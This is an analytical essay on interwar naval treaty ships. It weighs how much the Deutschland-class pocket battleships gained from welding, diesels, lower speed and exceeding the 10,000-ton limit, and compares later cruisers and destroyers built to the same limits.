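The six 11-inch guns fired about 3,960 pounds of shell in a salvo, while the eight 8-inch guns of a Kent-class cruiser fired about 2,050. In *Wonder Warship* (May 1929), Prendergast thought that a treaty cruiser that met the German ship could only keep out of range or run away. Battleships were too slow to catch it, and he counted only four armoured ships in the world that could both overtake and fight it: the British battlecruisers Hood, Renown, Repulse and Tiger. If several German ships attacked convoys in different oceans, Britain would not have enough battlecruisers to hunt them.

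He exaggerated in calling the design more formidable than Von der Tann, a German battlecruiser of about 19,000 tons from before the First World War. Von der Tann had eight 11-inch guns and an armour belt up to 10 inches thick, while Deutschland had six 11-inch guns and a belt up to 3 inches thick.

Germany also chose a favourable way of weighing the ships, as the Daily Telegraph's naval correspondent noted in *Poison-Gas Battleship* (1929). The Treaty of Versailles was more than two years older than the Washington definition of standard displacement, which excludes fuel, so its 10,000-ton limit could hardly have meant that. The correspondent took the limit to mean normal displacement, which includes some of the fuel. Deutschland's 10,600 tons plus two-thirds of its oil comes to about 12,400 tons, close to the German navy's design displacement of 12,430. On this reading, the ship was nearly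 a quarter over the limit. Leaving out the oil lowered the stated displacement by 1,800 tons, more than any engineering measure on board saved.

### How much did welding save?

Published claims of the weight saved in the hull range from 500 to 1,000 tons, and several cover more than welding. Prendergast gave a figure in his list of the ship's particulars. Kreutzberg's *Welding for Ship Construction Saves Weight, Reduces Cost* (1929) reports another from a May 1929 talk by James W. Owens, director of welding at the American shipyard Newport News. The Telegraph's correspondent and the U.S. Naval Institute writer gave theirs that July. Two more claims appeared early in the Second World War, when Graf Spee was in the news. Brett, the head of a British welding firm, made one in *Advantages of Welded Construction*, and Popular Mechanics published the other in *Welding of "Pocket" Battleship Saved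 500 Tons for Arms* (1940).

| Source | Tons saved | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Prendergast, May 1929 | 550 | Welding, better steel and light castings |
| Owens, May 1929 | 550 | Welding, alloy steel and light engines |
| *Poison-Gas Battleship*, July 1929 | "Well over 600" | Welding, special steel and alloys |
| U.S. Naval Institute, July 1929 | 800 | Welding in the hull and machinery of any 10,000-ton ship |
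| Brett, January 1940 | Up to 1,000 | Welding |
| Popular Mechanics, March 1940 | 500 | Welding |
| Later reference books | 15% of hull weight | Welding |

Prendergast and Owens probably took their 550 tons from the same German announcement, since the number is identical and only the explanation differs. Popular Mechanics may have rounded the figure and credited all of it to welding.

The 10 per cent saving from welding in the minesweeper Seagull provides a check on these claims. If the German hull had about 3,500 tons of steel structure, like the hypothetical cruiser B, and the yards welded 90 per cent of it, the same rate would save 315 tons. The 15 per cent reported for the Japanese ship Taigei would save about 470. That leaves 80 to 235 of the 550 tons for better steel and light castings, which fits the earlier estimates for those materials. So 550 tons is believable for all the measures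 together but a little high for welding alone.

The figure of 15 per cent in later books is harder to interpret. Fifteen per cent of the steel structure is 525 tons, close to Popular Mechanics' figure, while 15 per cent of a whole 5,000-ton hull, including the fittings, is 750 tons, which seems too much.

Brett's claimed saving of 1,000 tons would require welding to remove nearly a third of the weight of every part it joined. Owens showed photographs of German bulkheads that weighed 47 per cent less when welded, but he also described an all-welded floating target on which welding saved only 11 per cent overall. Brett had a welding business to promote, and his other argument was wrong. He wrote that the shock of firing 11-inch guns would shear the rivets of an ordinary hull, yet riveted British battleships had been firing 15-inch guns since the First World War.

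Deutschland's builders made the armour belt an integral part of the hull, as Hiraga had done in Yubari, and this may have saved more weight than any new steel. The Telegraph's correspondent credited part of the saving to a new steel of "phenomenal lightness and strength", but all structural steels have about the same density, and Germany's strong new steel, St 52, did not arrive until two years after Deutschland entered service.

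### How the engines worked

A diesel engine needs no boiler. A piston squeezes air in a cylinder until the air is hot enough to ignite oil sprayed into it, and the burning gas drives the piston back. Each cylinder does this once every two turns of the crankshaft in a four-stroke engine, and once every turn in a two-stroke engine. In a double-acting engine, the cylinder is closed at both ends and burns fuel alternately above and below the piston, so the piston delivers power in both directions.

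The German engineering company MAN built two-stroke, double-acting engines for the Deutschland class, so each cylinder gave four power strokes in the time an ordinary four-stroke cylinder gives one. A single-acting four-stroke engine with cylinders of the same size, running at the same speed and pressure, would have produced only about 1,800 horsepower instead of 7,100.

Pearce describes in *MAN Double-Acting Diesel Marine Engines* how the upper half of a cylinder worked. Near the end of its downward stroke, the piston uncovered openings in the middle of the cylinder wall. Burnt gas escaped through some of them while a separate pumping engine blew fresh air in through others. The air looped through the cylinder and pushed out the remaining gas. A rotating valve shut the exhaust passage before the piston covered the openings, so the pumps could fill the cylinder with air. The piston rose and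 compressed the air, and an injector sprayed in oil at about 4,000 pounds per square inch. Half a turn later, the same cycle took place in the lower half.

The arrangement was hard to build because the piston rod had to pass through the lower combustion space without letting hot gas escape. Combustion also heated the piston from both sides, so the builders cooled it with oil pumped through the rod.

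MAN had begun work on such an engine in 1909, hoping to power battleships. An explosion in January 1912 killed ten workers, and the six-cylinder version did not pass its acceptance test until 1917, too late to go into a ship. In 1926 the company started again with a new series under the engineer Gustav Pielstick. The table compares the wartime engine with the one in the Deutschland class.

| | Engine of 1917 | Deutschland class |
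|---|---|---|
| Cylinders | 6 | 9 |
| Bore and stroke (inches) | 33.4 × 41.3 | 16.5 × 22.8 |
| Total cylinder volume (litres) | 6,853 | 1,382 |
| Turns per minute | 135 | 450 |
| Horsepower | 12,200 | 7,100 |
| Horsepower per litre | 1.8 | 5.1 |

The newer engine produced 2.9 times as much power per litre and ran 3.3 times as fast. Higher speed therefore accounts for the whole gain. The engines turned too fast to drive large propellers directly, so four engines drove each of the two shafts through reduction gears.

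Welding saved weight in the engines as well as the hull. According to Pearce, each engine's main frame consisted of welded steel plates, which made it lighter than a cast one. The smaller engine parts may have been made of light alloys such as Silumin and Elektron.

### Seventeen pounds or thirty-one?

Early in 1929 the German defence minister announced that the new engines weighed only 8 kg (17.6 pounds) per horsepower, compared with 50 kg for the best diesels of 1918. The Telegraph's correspondent gave an average of 150 pounds per horsepower for the fastest motor liners and more than 300 for an ordinary slow-running ship's diesel.

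Pearce's figures put the finished engines at about 100 tonnes and 7,100 horsepower each, or 31 pounds per horsepower, three-quarters more than the minister's figure. The navy had ordered Deutschland's engines only in October 1928, so the minister can't have been reporting the weight of a finished one and was probably quoting a target. Brandes (2013) writes in *Erfahrungen der ehemaligen Kriegsmarine bei der Entwicklung schnelllaufender Schnellbootmotoren* that the navy asked for 6 to 8 kg (13 to 18 pounds) per horsepower in 1927–28, when the lightest engines of similar power weighed five to ten times as much. Brandes held a senior post in German naval machinery design until 1944 and wrote his account in 1955, largely from memory. Part of the gap may also come from what each figure includes.

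MAN's later engines show how difficult the target was. The weights below are for engines alone.

| Engine | Horsepower | Weight (tonnes) | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy's target, 1927–28 | – | – | 13–18 |
| Deutschland class, ordered 1928 | 7,100 | 100 | 31 |
| Planned battleships, 1938 | 12,500 | 225 | 40 |
| Planned battlecruisers, 1939 | 15,600 | 136.5 | 19 |
| Destroyer Z 51, 1940 | 10,000 | 50.8 | 11 |
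| Fast torpedo boats, mid-1930s | 2,000 | 3.8 | 4 |

The engine for the planned battlecruisers had cylinders of the same size as Deutschland's, arranged in a V, and came close to 8 kg per horsepower a decade later. But in its 200-hour test it ran at only 10,000 horsepower, or 30 pounds (about 14 kg) per horsepower. Allied aircraft sank the destroyer Z 51 before it was complete, so its much lighter engines were never proven in service.

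The torpedo-boat engine did go to sea, but it failed there. It had passed its trials on a solid test bed, but Brandes recalled that in a boat its frame twisted so much that the row of cylinders visibly snaked from side to side. The frame cracked, the pipes leaked, and the navy gave up the type after one series.

### Did the diesels save any tonnage?

Prendergast compared the German engines with Hood's machinery, which weighed about 83 pounds per horsepower, and concluded that Germany got four and three-quarter times as much power per ton of machinery. But Hood's figure covered the whole plant, while the German figure covered the engines alone. Hood's main engines and boilers weighed 66 pounds per horsepower by Kingcome's figures, and the actual diesels weighed 31. The German advantage was therefore about two to one, over a plant designed more than ten years earlier.

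The U.S. Naval Institute writer assumed that the 17 pounds per horsepower covered only the engines, and that shafts, gears, pumps and other equipment would double it to about 34 pounds. That was roughly the same as the steam plant of an American light cruiser, so on his figures the diesels saved no weight. The real engines were heavier than he assumed, which makes the comparison worse for the diesels. The table applies each rate to a ship of 54,000 horsepower, the designed power of the Deutschland class.

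| Machinery | What the weight includes | Pounds per horsepower | Tons for 54,000 hp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel, as reported in 1929 | Engines | 17.6 | 420 |
| Diesel, as built | Engines | 33 | 790 |
| Diesel, as built, with 17 pounds for the rest | Whole plant | 50 | 1,200 |
| Steam, American cruisers of 1929 | Whole plant | 34 | 820 |
| Best possible steam, American forecast of 1929 | Whole plant | 20–25 | 480–600 |
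| Steam, British D class | Engines and boilers | 47 | 1,130 |
| Steam, British cruiser of the 1940s | Engines and boilers | 30 | 720 |

The table lists the as-built diesels at 33 pounds per horsepower because it divides their weight by the ship's designed 54,000 horsepower, slightly less than the engines' combined rating. On trials Deutschland produced only about 48,000 horsepower but still exceeded its designed speed.

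The diesels weighed nearly 400 tons more than American steam machinery would have. This may overstate the difference, because the American writer's figure of 34 pounds per horsepower looks low. He also estimated that halving a cruiser's power would save 1,000 tons, which implies about 45 pounds per horsepower. At that rate, a steam plant for Deutschland would have weighed about 1,085 tons, only about 110 tons less than the diesels.

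The diesels compare most favourably with the steam machinery of the British D class, designed during the First World War. The British engines and boilers would have weighed 340 tons more at this power, although that figure probably includes gears, which the diesel figure leaves out. By the 1940s British steam machinery was lighter than the German diesels. NavWeaps also judges that the diesels gave much less power for their weight than Germany's own high-pressure steam plants. They were a remarkable advance on earlier diesels, but they only came close to the weight that steam had already reached.

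### Range

The diesels' real advantage was that they burned less fuel. The U.S. Naval Institute writer put their consumption at 0.45 pounds of oil per horsepower per hour, compared with about 0.6 for the most advanced steam plant he could imagine and 0.8 for the American cruisers then under construction.

These rates make the published range believable. The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a ship that needs 54,000 horsepower for 26 knots needs about 24,600 for 20 knots. At 20 knots, 10,000 miles takes 500 hours, and at 0.45 pounds per horsepower-hour the engines would burn about 2,470 tons of oil. Deutschland carried 2,710 tons, which leaves about 240 for generators and heating. Steam machinery burning 0.8 pounds per horsepower-hour would have used up the same 2,470 tons in about 5,600 miles. Prendergast gave 4,500 miles at 20 knots for an average steam battleship.

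The steam ship would have needed another 2,100 tons of oil to cover 10,000 miles. The oil would not have counted towards standard displacement, but the larger hull needed to carry it would have. So if the German navy had insisted on that range from the start, the diesels saved tonnage indirectly. But the treaty did not require such a range, and a designer who wanted the heaviest possible guns and armour could have fitted steam and accepted a shorter one.

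The American writer proposed another solution for high-speed warships, using high-pressure steam for full speed and a small diesel-electric plant for 12 to 15 knots. Germany tried similar mixed machinery in its light cruisers. Leipzig had steam turbines on its outer shafts and four MAN diesels on the middle one.

Deutschland confirmed its range at sea in spring 1935, when it covered 12,286 nautical miles in about 32 days at an average of 16 knots, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. The ship could also lie still in mid-ocean with its engines off and then reach full speed almost at once. Cold turbines took about two hours to reach full power, so a steamship waiting for targets had to keep burning oil.

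### Vibration and burst welds

The engines shook the ships badly. In 1930 the navy asked the Heinrich Hertz Institute to study vibration in its diesel ships, and the tests ran from 1931 to 1934. Weapons and Warfare reports that the engines shook the whole ship as strongly as the propellers did, and that the exhaust made an intolerable noise. At some speeds the rangefinders were useless. At others, their operators soon tired, and equipment high in the mast sometimes could not be used. This weakened the ship's main advantage, its guns' range of nearly 40,000 yards, because the crew had to measure the distance to a target to use that range effectively.

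Soon after the first ships entered service, welded seams and the corners of the engine foundations burst. The damage spread so quickly that crews had to restrict engine speed. Brown also records a fair amount of cracking in the class's welded structure, though none of it serious.

The weight saving caused some of this trouble. The navy had demanded that even the engine foundations be light, and later had to strengthen Deutschland's foundations and engine frames. By February 1938, after some 130,000 miles, the ship's engine mountings were cracking and needed an extensive overhaul. Some of the original saving had therefore come from making the structure too weak, as in the Japanese cruiser Mogami.

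Engineers learned to control the vibration. On Admiral Scheer, the armoured control position at the top of the mast had its own suspension with a liquid damper, which cut the vibration there by 90 per cent. The early faults were worst in Deutschland and mildest in Graf Spee.

Opinions differ on how reliable Graf Spee's engines were. Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, wrote to MAN in July 1940 that they had met every demand during the ship's cruise in the South Atlantic. One of the ship's officers recalled that the ship exceeded its designed speed by half a knot at the Battle of the River Plate, despite four months at sea and a badly fouled hull. But the engines' poor condition was one reason the captain, Hans Langsdorff, scuttled the ship four days later. Both accounts can be true, since engines can run at full speed in a battle and still need an overhaul before a long voyage home.

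The diesels' early faults helped supporters of steam in the navy. In November 1933 Raeder asked his departments to compare diesel and steam machinery, and the general naval office favoured turbines. Raeder later said he had meant steam only as a stopgap until MAN could offer a more powerful diesel. The navy returned to large diesels in 1938 but completed no diesel-powered ship bigger than the Deutschlands.

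### Speed and armour

Accepting a lower speed saved more weight than any of the new methods. The U.S. Naval Institute writer noted that the German ship had less than half the power of the fast 10,000-ton cruisers, and estimated that this alone released 1,000 tons for guns and armour. At his own figure of 34 pounds per horsepower, however, halving a 100,000-horsepower plant saves about 760 tons, so a fair range is 760 to 1,000 tons.

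By the cube rule, halving the power reduces speed by only about a fifth, so a ship that could make 32.5 knots at full power would still make nearly 26. This trade-off suited a ship with 11-inch guns, which needed to be faster than battleships but could fight most cruisers that caught it.

Prendergast instead attributed a saving of 1,550 tons to lighter machinery (1,000 tons) and the hull (550 tons), without mentioning that the ship had given up several knots. Much or all of the machinery saving was the same weight that the American writer attributed to lower speed, so adding the two claims together would count that weight twice.

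Prendergast also thought that nearly half the standard displacement could go into protection, but the finished ships had far less. Deutschland's belt was 80 mm thick at most, and its main armoured deck and torpedo bulkheads were up to 45 mm. Even if all this had run the full length of the ship at full thickness, with a belt 12 feet deep and bulkheads 20 feet deep, it would have weighed only about 2,500 tons. The real plates covered less, and turret armour would not have brought the total near 5,000 tons. In the first two ships, the armoured deck did not reach the full width of the hull, because there was no weight to spare.

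The ships therefore had a battleship's guns with a cruiser's armour. Dunkerque, the French battleship built in reply, had a 225 mm armour belt. Giving Deutschland a belt of that thickness, 400 feet long and 12 feet deep, would have added about 1,000 tons.

In May 1937, during the Spanish Civil War, bombers attacked Deutschland at Ibiza, hitting the ship with two bombs and killing 31 of the crew. Weapons and Warfare treats the attack as a lesson about the ship's weak deck armour, but one bomb burst above the main armoured deck and the other near a 5.9-inch gun, so neither really tested that deck.

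### The ledger

The table below compares the Deutschland class with an imaginary riveted, steam-driven cruiser of exactly 10,000 treaty tons and 100,000 horsepower. It shows how many tons each design choice freed for guns and armour. The diesel entry is negative because diesels probably left less weight for them. The table omits thin armour because treaty cruisers had it too.

| Source of extra weight (tons) | Deutschland | Admiral Scheer | Admiral Graf Spee |
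|---|---|---|---|
| Lower speed | 760 to 1,000 | 760 to 1,000 | 760 to 1,000 |
| Welding, better steel and light alloys | 550 | 550 | 550 |
| Diesels instead of steam | −400 to −100 | −400 to −100 | −400 to −100 |
| Excess over 10,000 tons | 600 | 1,550 | 2,340 |
| Total | 1,510 to 2,050 | 2,460 to 3,000 | 3,250 to 3,790 |

In Deutschland, lower speed provided about half of the extra weight, and exceeding the nominal 10,000 tons provided another 30 to 40 per cent. New technology provided 10 to 22 per cent, after subtracting the weight added by the diesels. In Graf Spee, the excess displacement provided between 60 and 70 per cent.

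Deutschland was 600 tons over the 10,000-ton limit, slightly more than the 550 tons credited to welding, steel and castings together. Admiral Scheer was 1,550 tons over, which happens to equal the total saving Prendergast claimed for hull and machinery, and Graf Spee's excess was almost 800 tons larger than that. The Telegraph correspondent's "well over 600" tons, the American writer's 800 and Brett's 1,000 are the only hull savings claimed in tons that are larger than Deutschland's excess, and all three are smaller than Admiral Scheer's. Brown remarks drily that welding helped to hold the class to "only" 1,700 tons over the limit.

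The bigger guns probably took only a small part of the extra weight. The American writer judged that the German battery weighed at most 50 per cent more than an American 10,000-ton cruiser's. If the American battery weighed about 1,000 tons, which is a guess, the German one added at most 500 tons. The rest of the extra weight could go into protection. This fits the German argument, reported by Weapons and Warfare, that any breach of the limit protected the ship and added nothing to its hitting power. Graf Spee, the heaviest of the class, had the same six guns as Deutschland but a thicker belt and an armoured deck that ran the full width of the hull.

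### Nothing magical

The U.S. Naval Institute writer saw no sign of "anything magical about the vessel" in the published figures, even before anyone outside Germany knew that it would be overweight. He thought other countries could build something similar if they gave their engineers the same freedom and money. He expected the ship to cost two or three times as much as a light cruiser built in Germany, and asked whether the American or British navy would rather have one of them or two ordinary treaty cruisers. He advised navies that already had battleships to copy the welding, the alloys and the light diesel as a cruising engine, but not the ship itself, because they could get more for their money from a cheaper design.

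His doubts were sound, although he was too generous about the weight of the engines. The Battle of the River Plate also supported part of his judgement. In December 1939 three British cruisers with 8-inch and 6-inch guns fought Graf Spee and damaged it enough to send it into port, which readers of Prendergast's article would not have expected.

Germany offered to stop building Deutschland, the first of the class, if the other powers admitted Germany to the Washington treaty with 125,000 tons of capital ships. Britain and the United States were willing to make concessions, but France refused any change to the Treaty of Versailles. Since the ships were officially within the 10,000-ton limit, the Allies could not forbid them.

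France instead laid down Dunkerque in December 1932, using its remaining right to build capital ships. Dunkerque had a standard displacement of 26,500 tons, eight 13-inch guns and a designed speed of 29.5 knots, so it could catch and destroy a Deutschland. It displaced 2.5 times as much as Deutschland actually did, and its salvo of about 9,900 pounds was also 2.5 times as heavy. The two ships therefore fired almost the same weight of shell per ton of standard displacement, so Germany's new methods had not given Deutschland more firepower per actual ton than a steam-driven battleship. Dunkerque was also faster and had a belt nearly three times as thick, although the comparison favours it somewhat because a larger ship needs less power per ton for a given speed.

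Germany had planned a fourth and fifth pocket battleship. After Dunkerque it redesigned them as the much larger Scharnhorst and Gneisenau, which carried nine 11-inch guns each, displaced about 32,000 tons and used steam turbines.

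## What did ships built to the same limit show?

The estimates so far come from adding up the weight saved on plates, rivets and boilers. Finished ships provide a separate check. The treaties kept the tonnage limit for a cruiser or destroyer fixed for years, so comparing early and late ships shows how much more a navy could fit into the same tonnage.

Comparing ships built to the same limit is a rough experiment, because a later ship could be better for any of four reasons: its builders made the hull and machinery lighter, its designers used tonnage that earlier ships had left unused, its designers gave up one quality to get more of another, or its navy exceeded the limit.

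Most of the gain in American cruisers came from using previously unused tonnage. American destroyers gained about as much from lighter construction as from growing larger. The Japanese cruiser Mogami and the German Admiral Hipper were both at least a third heavier than declared.

### The 10,000-ton cruiser

The table gives standard reference-book figures for six cruisers with 8-inch guns. Armour varied in thickness along a ship, so some entries are ranges.

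| Ship | Completed | Declared (tons) | Actual (tons) | 8-inch guns | Belt (in) | Thickest turret armour (in) | shp | Knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent (Britain) | 1928 | 10,000 | 9,850 | 8 | 1 (4 at magazines) | 1 | 80,000 | 31.5 |
| Pensacola (US) | 1930 | 9,100 | 9,100 | 10 | 2.5–4 | 2.5 | 107,000 | 32.5 |
| Portland (US) | 1933 | 9,800 | 9,800 | 9 | 3.25–5 | 2.5 | 107,000 | 32.7 |
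| New Orleans (US) | 1934 | 9,950 | 9,950 | 9 | 3–5 | 6–8 | 107,000 | 32.7 |
| Algérie (France) | 1934 | 10,000 | About 10,000 | 8 | 4.3 | 4 | 84,000 | 31 |
| Wichita (US) | 1939 | 10,000 | 10,589 | 9 | 4–6.4 | 8 | 100,000 | 33 |

Pensacola was 900 tons under the 10,000-ton limit. Its designers had feared exceeding the limit and left large margins, while the navy paid bonuses to builders who saved weight. The yards welded more than ever before and used aluminium where they could. The next six American cruisers were also 700 to 1,000 tons under the limit. The United States could not use the unused tonnage for another 8-inch cruiser, because the 1930 treaty allowed it only 18 such ships.

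These thinly armoured ships became known as "tinclads". Shells fall more steeply at long range, so they threaten a ship's belt when fired from nearby and its deck when fired from far away. According to History of War's *Pensacola Class Cruisers*, later calculations showed that an 8-inch shell could pierce Pensacola's belt at up to 24,000 yards and the deck over its magazines from 16,000 yards outward. The ship was therefore not safe from another treaty cruiser at any range.

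Armour made up about 6 per cent of Pensacola's displacement (roughly 550 tons) and about 15 per cent of New Orleans's (roughly 1,500 tons). The table below shows where the weight for the extra armour could have come from. The entries for equipment and guns are guesses, and the entry for lighter construction is the remainder.

| From Pensacola to New Orleans | Tons |
|---|---|
| Extra armour | 950 |
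| More anti-aircraft guns and other equipment | 50 to 200 |
| Supplied by tonnage that Pensacola left unused | 850 |
| Supplied by carrying one gun and one turret fewer, and no torpedo tubes | 100 to 200 |
| Supplied by lighter hull and machinery | 0 to 200 |

The last row probably understates what lighter construction contributed. Some of the 850 tons were available only because the yards had used welding and aluminium in Pensacola, so weight saved in the late 1920s went into armour in 1934. The figures cannot show how much of the 850 tons came from those savings and how much from the designers' excessive caution, so lighter construction could account for anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the extra armour.

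Two later ships of the New Orleans class, Quincy and Vincennes, suggest an answer in between. Severini and Biddle (2026) list Astoria, launched in 1933, at 9,950 tons, and Quincy and Vincennes, launched two to three years later, at 9,375 and 9,400 tons. All three had the same guns and the same thickness of belt and turret armour. The difference of 550 to 575 tons is slightly more than the 385 to 490 tons estimated earlier for welding, D steel and aluminium on cruiser B. But reference works give Vincennes the same fully loaded weight as the rest of the class, 12,463 tons, so some or all of the difference may come from how the navy kept its records.

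Designers also traded one quality for another from the start. Around January 1925 the US Navy drew several alternatives for what became Pensacola. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Photo #: S-584-196* describes one that kept twelve 8-inch guns but gave up speed, making 32.5 knots, to carry some armour. Another, in Shipscribe's *Photo #: S-584-204*, had only nine guns, to show the navy's General Board what limiting size and cost would require. The navy settled on ten guns for Pensacola, but every later American 8-inch cruiser had nine.

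Designers also freed weight for armour by making the hull smaller. Portland had already used most of the spare tonnage, partly on a hull 610 feet long. New Orleans weighed about the same, but its hull was 22 feet shorter and more than 4 feet narrower.

Kent and Algérie had the same number of guns and almost the same speed, but very different armour. Algérie was six years newer, and its builders used more welding. But Kent had a roomy, high-sided hull for long ocean voyages. It carried more than 3,000 tons of oil, while Algérie carried less than 2,000, and the extra hull needed to hold that oil counted towards the limit. In refits from the mid-1930s, the Royal Navy gave Kent and its sisters a 4½-inch belt, and on two of them it cut away a deck at the stern to save weight.

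Wichita had the thickest belt of the six but was 589 tons over the limit. Its belt was up to 1.4 inches thicker than New Orleans's. On a belt 300 feet long and 12 feet deep on each side, that would add about 180 tons, so the excess was more than enough to account for the thicker armor. After the limits ended, American designers soon produced even heavier cruisers. According to History of War, the Cleveland class was 2,000 tons heavier than Pensacola, although it carried only 6-inch guns.

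### The 1,500-ton destroyer

The 1930 treaty allowed destroyers of up to 1,850 tons, but a navy could use only 16 per cent of its destroyer tonnage allowance for ships above 1,500 tons. This made 1,500 tons the usual limit. The table compares three American classes with the Clemson class, a First World War design. It includes only the guns and torpedo tubes that a ship could fire to one side at once.

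| Class | First ship completed | Standard displacement (tons) | Guns | Shells in one broadside (lb) | Torpedo tubes (usable on one side) | shp | Knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemson | 1919 | About 1,200 | Four 4-inch | 99 | 12 (6) | 27,000 | 35 |
| Farragut | 1934 | 1,365 | Five 5-inch | 275 | 8 (8) | 42,800 | 36.5 |
| Mahan | 1936 | About 1,500 | Five 5-inch | 275 | 12 (8) | 49,000 | 36.5 |
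| Benham | 1939 | About 1,650 | Four 5-inch | 220 | 16 (8) | 50,000 | 38.5 |

Farragut had nearly three times Clemson's broadside on about 14 per cent more displacement. Part of this gain added almost no weight, because it came from placing all of Farragut's guns on the centreline, where they could fire to either side. Clemson had two of its four guns on opposite sides of the ship, so only three could fire at the same target. The broadside figure also leaves out the new 5-inch gun's ability to fire at aircraft.

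Lighter machinery helped too. By Kingcome's figures, the output of British destroyer machinery rose from 77 to 95 shp per ton of engines and boilers between the First World War and the 1940s. If American machinery had improved as much by 1934, Farragut's would have weighed about 450 tons instead of 555. Welding saved 4 per cent of the minesweeper Seagull's displacement, and the same rate would have freed another 55 tons in Farragut. Lighter machinery and welding therefore supplied at most 160 tons, about the same as the ship's growth of 165 tons.

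Farragut was still 135 tons under the 1,500-ton limit. The Mahan class used that tonnage for four more torpedo tubes and 6,200 more horsepower. The navy gave the Benham class one fewer gun and another four tubes, and the ships exceeded 1,500 tons by about 150. The treaty had expired by the time they were complete, so the excess broke no rule. Severini and Biddle still list the Benham-class destroyer Wilson at 1,500 tons.

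Benham's broadside weighed a third less per ton of displacement than Farragut's. Benham had twice as many torpedo tubes, but half of them were on each side, so it could fire no more torpedoes at once in either direction than Farragut could. The American torpedo of 1942 also often ran at the wrong depth or failed to explode, faults that had little effect on the weight of a torpedo tube. Its maximum range was 15,000 yards, compared with 44,000 for the Japanese Type 93.

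### Two ships well over the limit

Japan declared the cruiser Mogami at 8,500 tons. Reference works give 13,670 tons for the finished ship, a figure that must include fuel. The ship's standard displacement was roughly 11,400 tons if it includes a full load of about 2,200 tons of oil, or about 12,200 if it includes two-thirds of that load. Germany declared Admiral Hipper at 10,000 tons, but the ship weighed 18,200 fully loaded and about 14,000 by the treaty definition. The table compares each ship with an American one that had similar guns.

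| Ship | Declared (tons) | Actual (tons) | Excess | Main guns | Belt (in) | shp | Knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mogami | 8,500 | 11,400–12,200 | 34–44% | Fifteen 6.1-inch | 3.9 | 152,000 | 37 |
| Brooklyn (US, 1937) | 10,000 | 9,770 | None | Fifteen 6-inch | 5 | 100,000 | 32.5 |
| Admiral Hipper | 10,000 | About 14,000 | 40% | Eight 8-inch | 3.1 | 132,000 | 32 |
| Wichita | 10,000 | 10,589 | 6% | Nine 8-inch | 4–6.4 | 100,000 | 33 |

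Mogami had the same number of guns as Brooklyn but was actually 17 to 25 per cent heavier, so its design was less extraordinary than its declared tonnage suggested. Much of the extra weight went into speed. At the modern British rate of 30 pounds per horsepower, Mogami's extra 52,000 horsepower would need about 700 tons of engines and boilers. Repairs after its welds cracked had also added weight to the hull.

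If the other three ships of the class were as heavy as Mogami, the four together exceeded their declared weight by 11,600 to 14,800 tons, or 12 to 15 per cent of the 100,450 tons that Japan was allowed for cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less. After the treaties lapsed, Japan replaced the fifteen smaller guns on each ship with ten 8-inch ones, which put the ships outside their gun category as well.

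Admiral Hipper was 4,000 tons over the limit but had one gun fewer and a thinner belt than Wichita. The German ship also had twelve torpedo tubes, a heavy anti-aircraft battery and a troublesome high-pressure steam plant. So exceeding the limit did not always make a cruiser stronger, at least in a gun duel. In Graf Spee, by contrast, most of the excess weight went into protection.

### What counts as fighting power?

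Scientific American's *Warship Tonnage of the Principal Naval Powers* defended tonnage as a measure of fighting power in December 1907. The writer argued that two competent designers, given the same displacement, would produce ships of about equal value, because one would gain in armour what the other gained in guns or speed. The comparison had to exclude obsolete ships, and the US Navy's intelligence office, which compared navies by tonnage, left out most ships more than twenty years old. The writer thought that scoring ships on guns, armour and speed would be better in principle, though still not conclusive.

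But a points system has to set how much each quality counts, and there is no agreed rule for comparing firepower with armour. New Orleans, for example, fired 10 per cent less weight of shells than Pensacola but carried 2.7 times the weight of armour.

How much each quality should count also depends on the war a navy expects. *Historical Review of Cruiser Characteristics, Roles and Missions* (Sims, Bosworth and colleagues, 2005) describes French and Italian cruisers that gave up range and other qualities for speed and armament. These ships were well suited to a sea with short distances but poorly suited to the Pacific. The review also points out that a battleship scaled down evenly makes a bad cruiser, because it is too weak to fight battleships, too slow to catch commerce raiders, and more heavily armed and armoured than scouting requires.

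Armour protected ships better against some weapons than others. According to *what does it take to sink a ship* (2011), the United States lost 23 battleships, carriers and cruisers in the Second World War. Torpedoes helped to sink 17 of them, and gunfire alone sank only two. Armour may be one reason why gunfire sank so few.

One of those two was the treaty cruiser Astoria, which took at least 65 shell hits at the Battle of Savo Island in August 1942 and sank only after a magazine exploded nine hours later. Its turrets had 6 inches of armour, and two of the three still worked when the Japanese ships left. The turrets on the Japanese flagship Chokai had an inch of armour, and a single hit from Astoria disabled one of the five. The American designers had put some of their spare tonnage into turret armour, which proved useful but did not save the ship.

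### How many hits can a bigger ship take?

Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, defines staying power as a ship's ability to absorb hits and keep fighting. In many naval wargames, staying power is assumed to be proportional to displacement, according to *Staying power models and naval wargames* (2011). But in 1990 two American analysts, Thomas Beall and Richard Humphrey, found that it rose roughly with the cube root of displacement. By that rule, a ship must be eight times as heavy to take twice as many hits.

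Larham (2011), in *Historical Data in Modelling Warships Battle Damage Survival Probability*, doubts Beall's curve. Beall fitted it only to ships that hits had put out of action, leaving out those that fought on. He also mixed armoured with unarmoured ships, and shells with torpedoes. Larham reasons instead from how explosives work. If a ship fails when a certain share of its volume is destroyed, staying power should rise in direct proportion to displacement. If area matters, it should rise with the two-thirds power of displacement, and if length matters, with the cube root.

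The table applies these three rules to a ship twice as large and to one 12 per cent larger. For cruiser B, a 5 per cent saving in hull and machinery weight was equivalent to the 12 per cent increase in size.

| What has to be destroyed | Power of displacement | Extra hits, ship twice as large | Extra hits, ship 12% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1/3 | 26% | 4% |
| Area | 2/3 | 59% | 8% |
| Volume | 1 | 100% | 12% |

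Larham then looked for the exponent that best fitted Second World War records, counting both surviving and lost ships. For carriers hit by bombs in the Pacific it was about 0.7, close to the rule for area. For British cruisers hit by torpedoes it was 1.33. Adding two fast minelayers lowered that to 0.66, and adding British carriers lowered it to 0.32, mainly because a single torpedo had sunk Ark Royal. The result is not firm, because adding a few ships changes it so much, and Larham concludes that the data fit anything from the cube root to direct proportion.

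Humphrey's own figures for torpedoes, as Larham quotes them, also rise faster than the cube root of tonnage. They give 1.6 torpedoes for an 80 per cent chance of sinking a 3,000-ton ship and 3.5 for a 15,000-ton ship, so the number needed rises roughly as tonnage to the power 0.49. Larham's figures for the same two sizes, 0.88 and 2.48, imply a power of 0.64.

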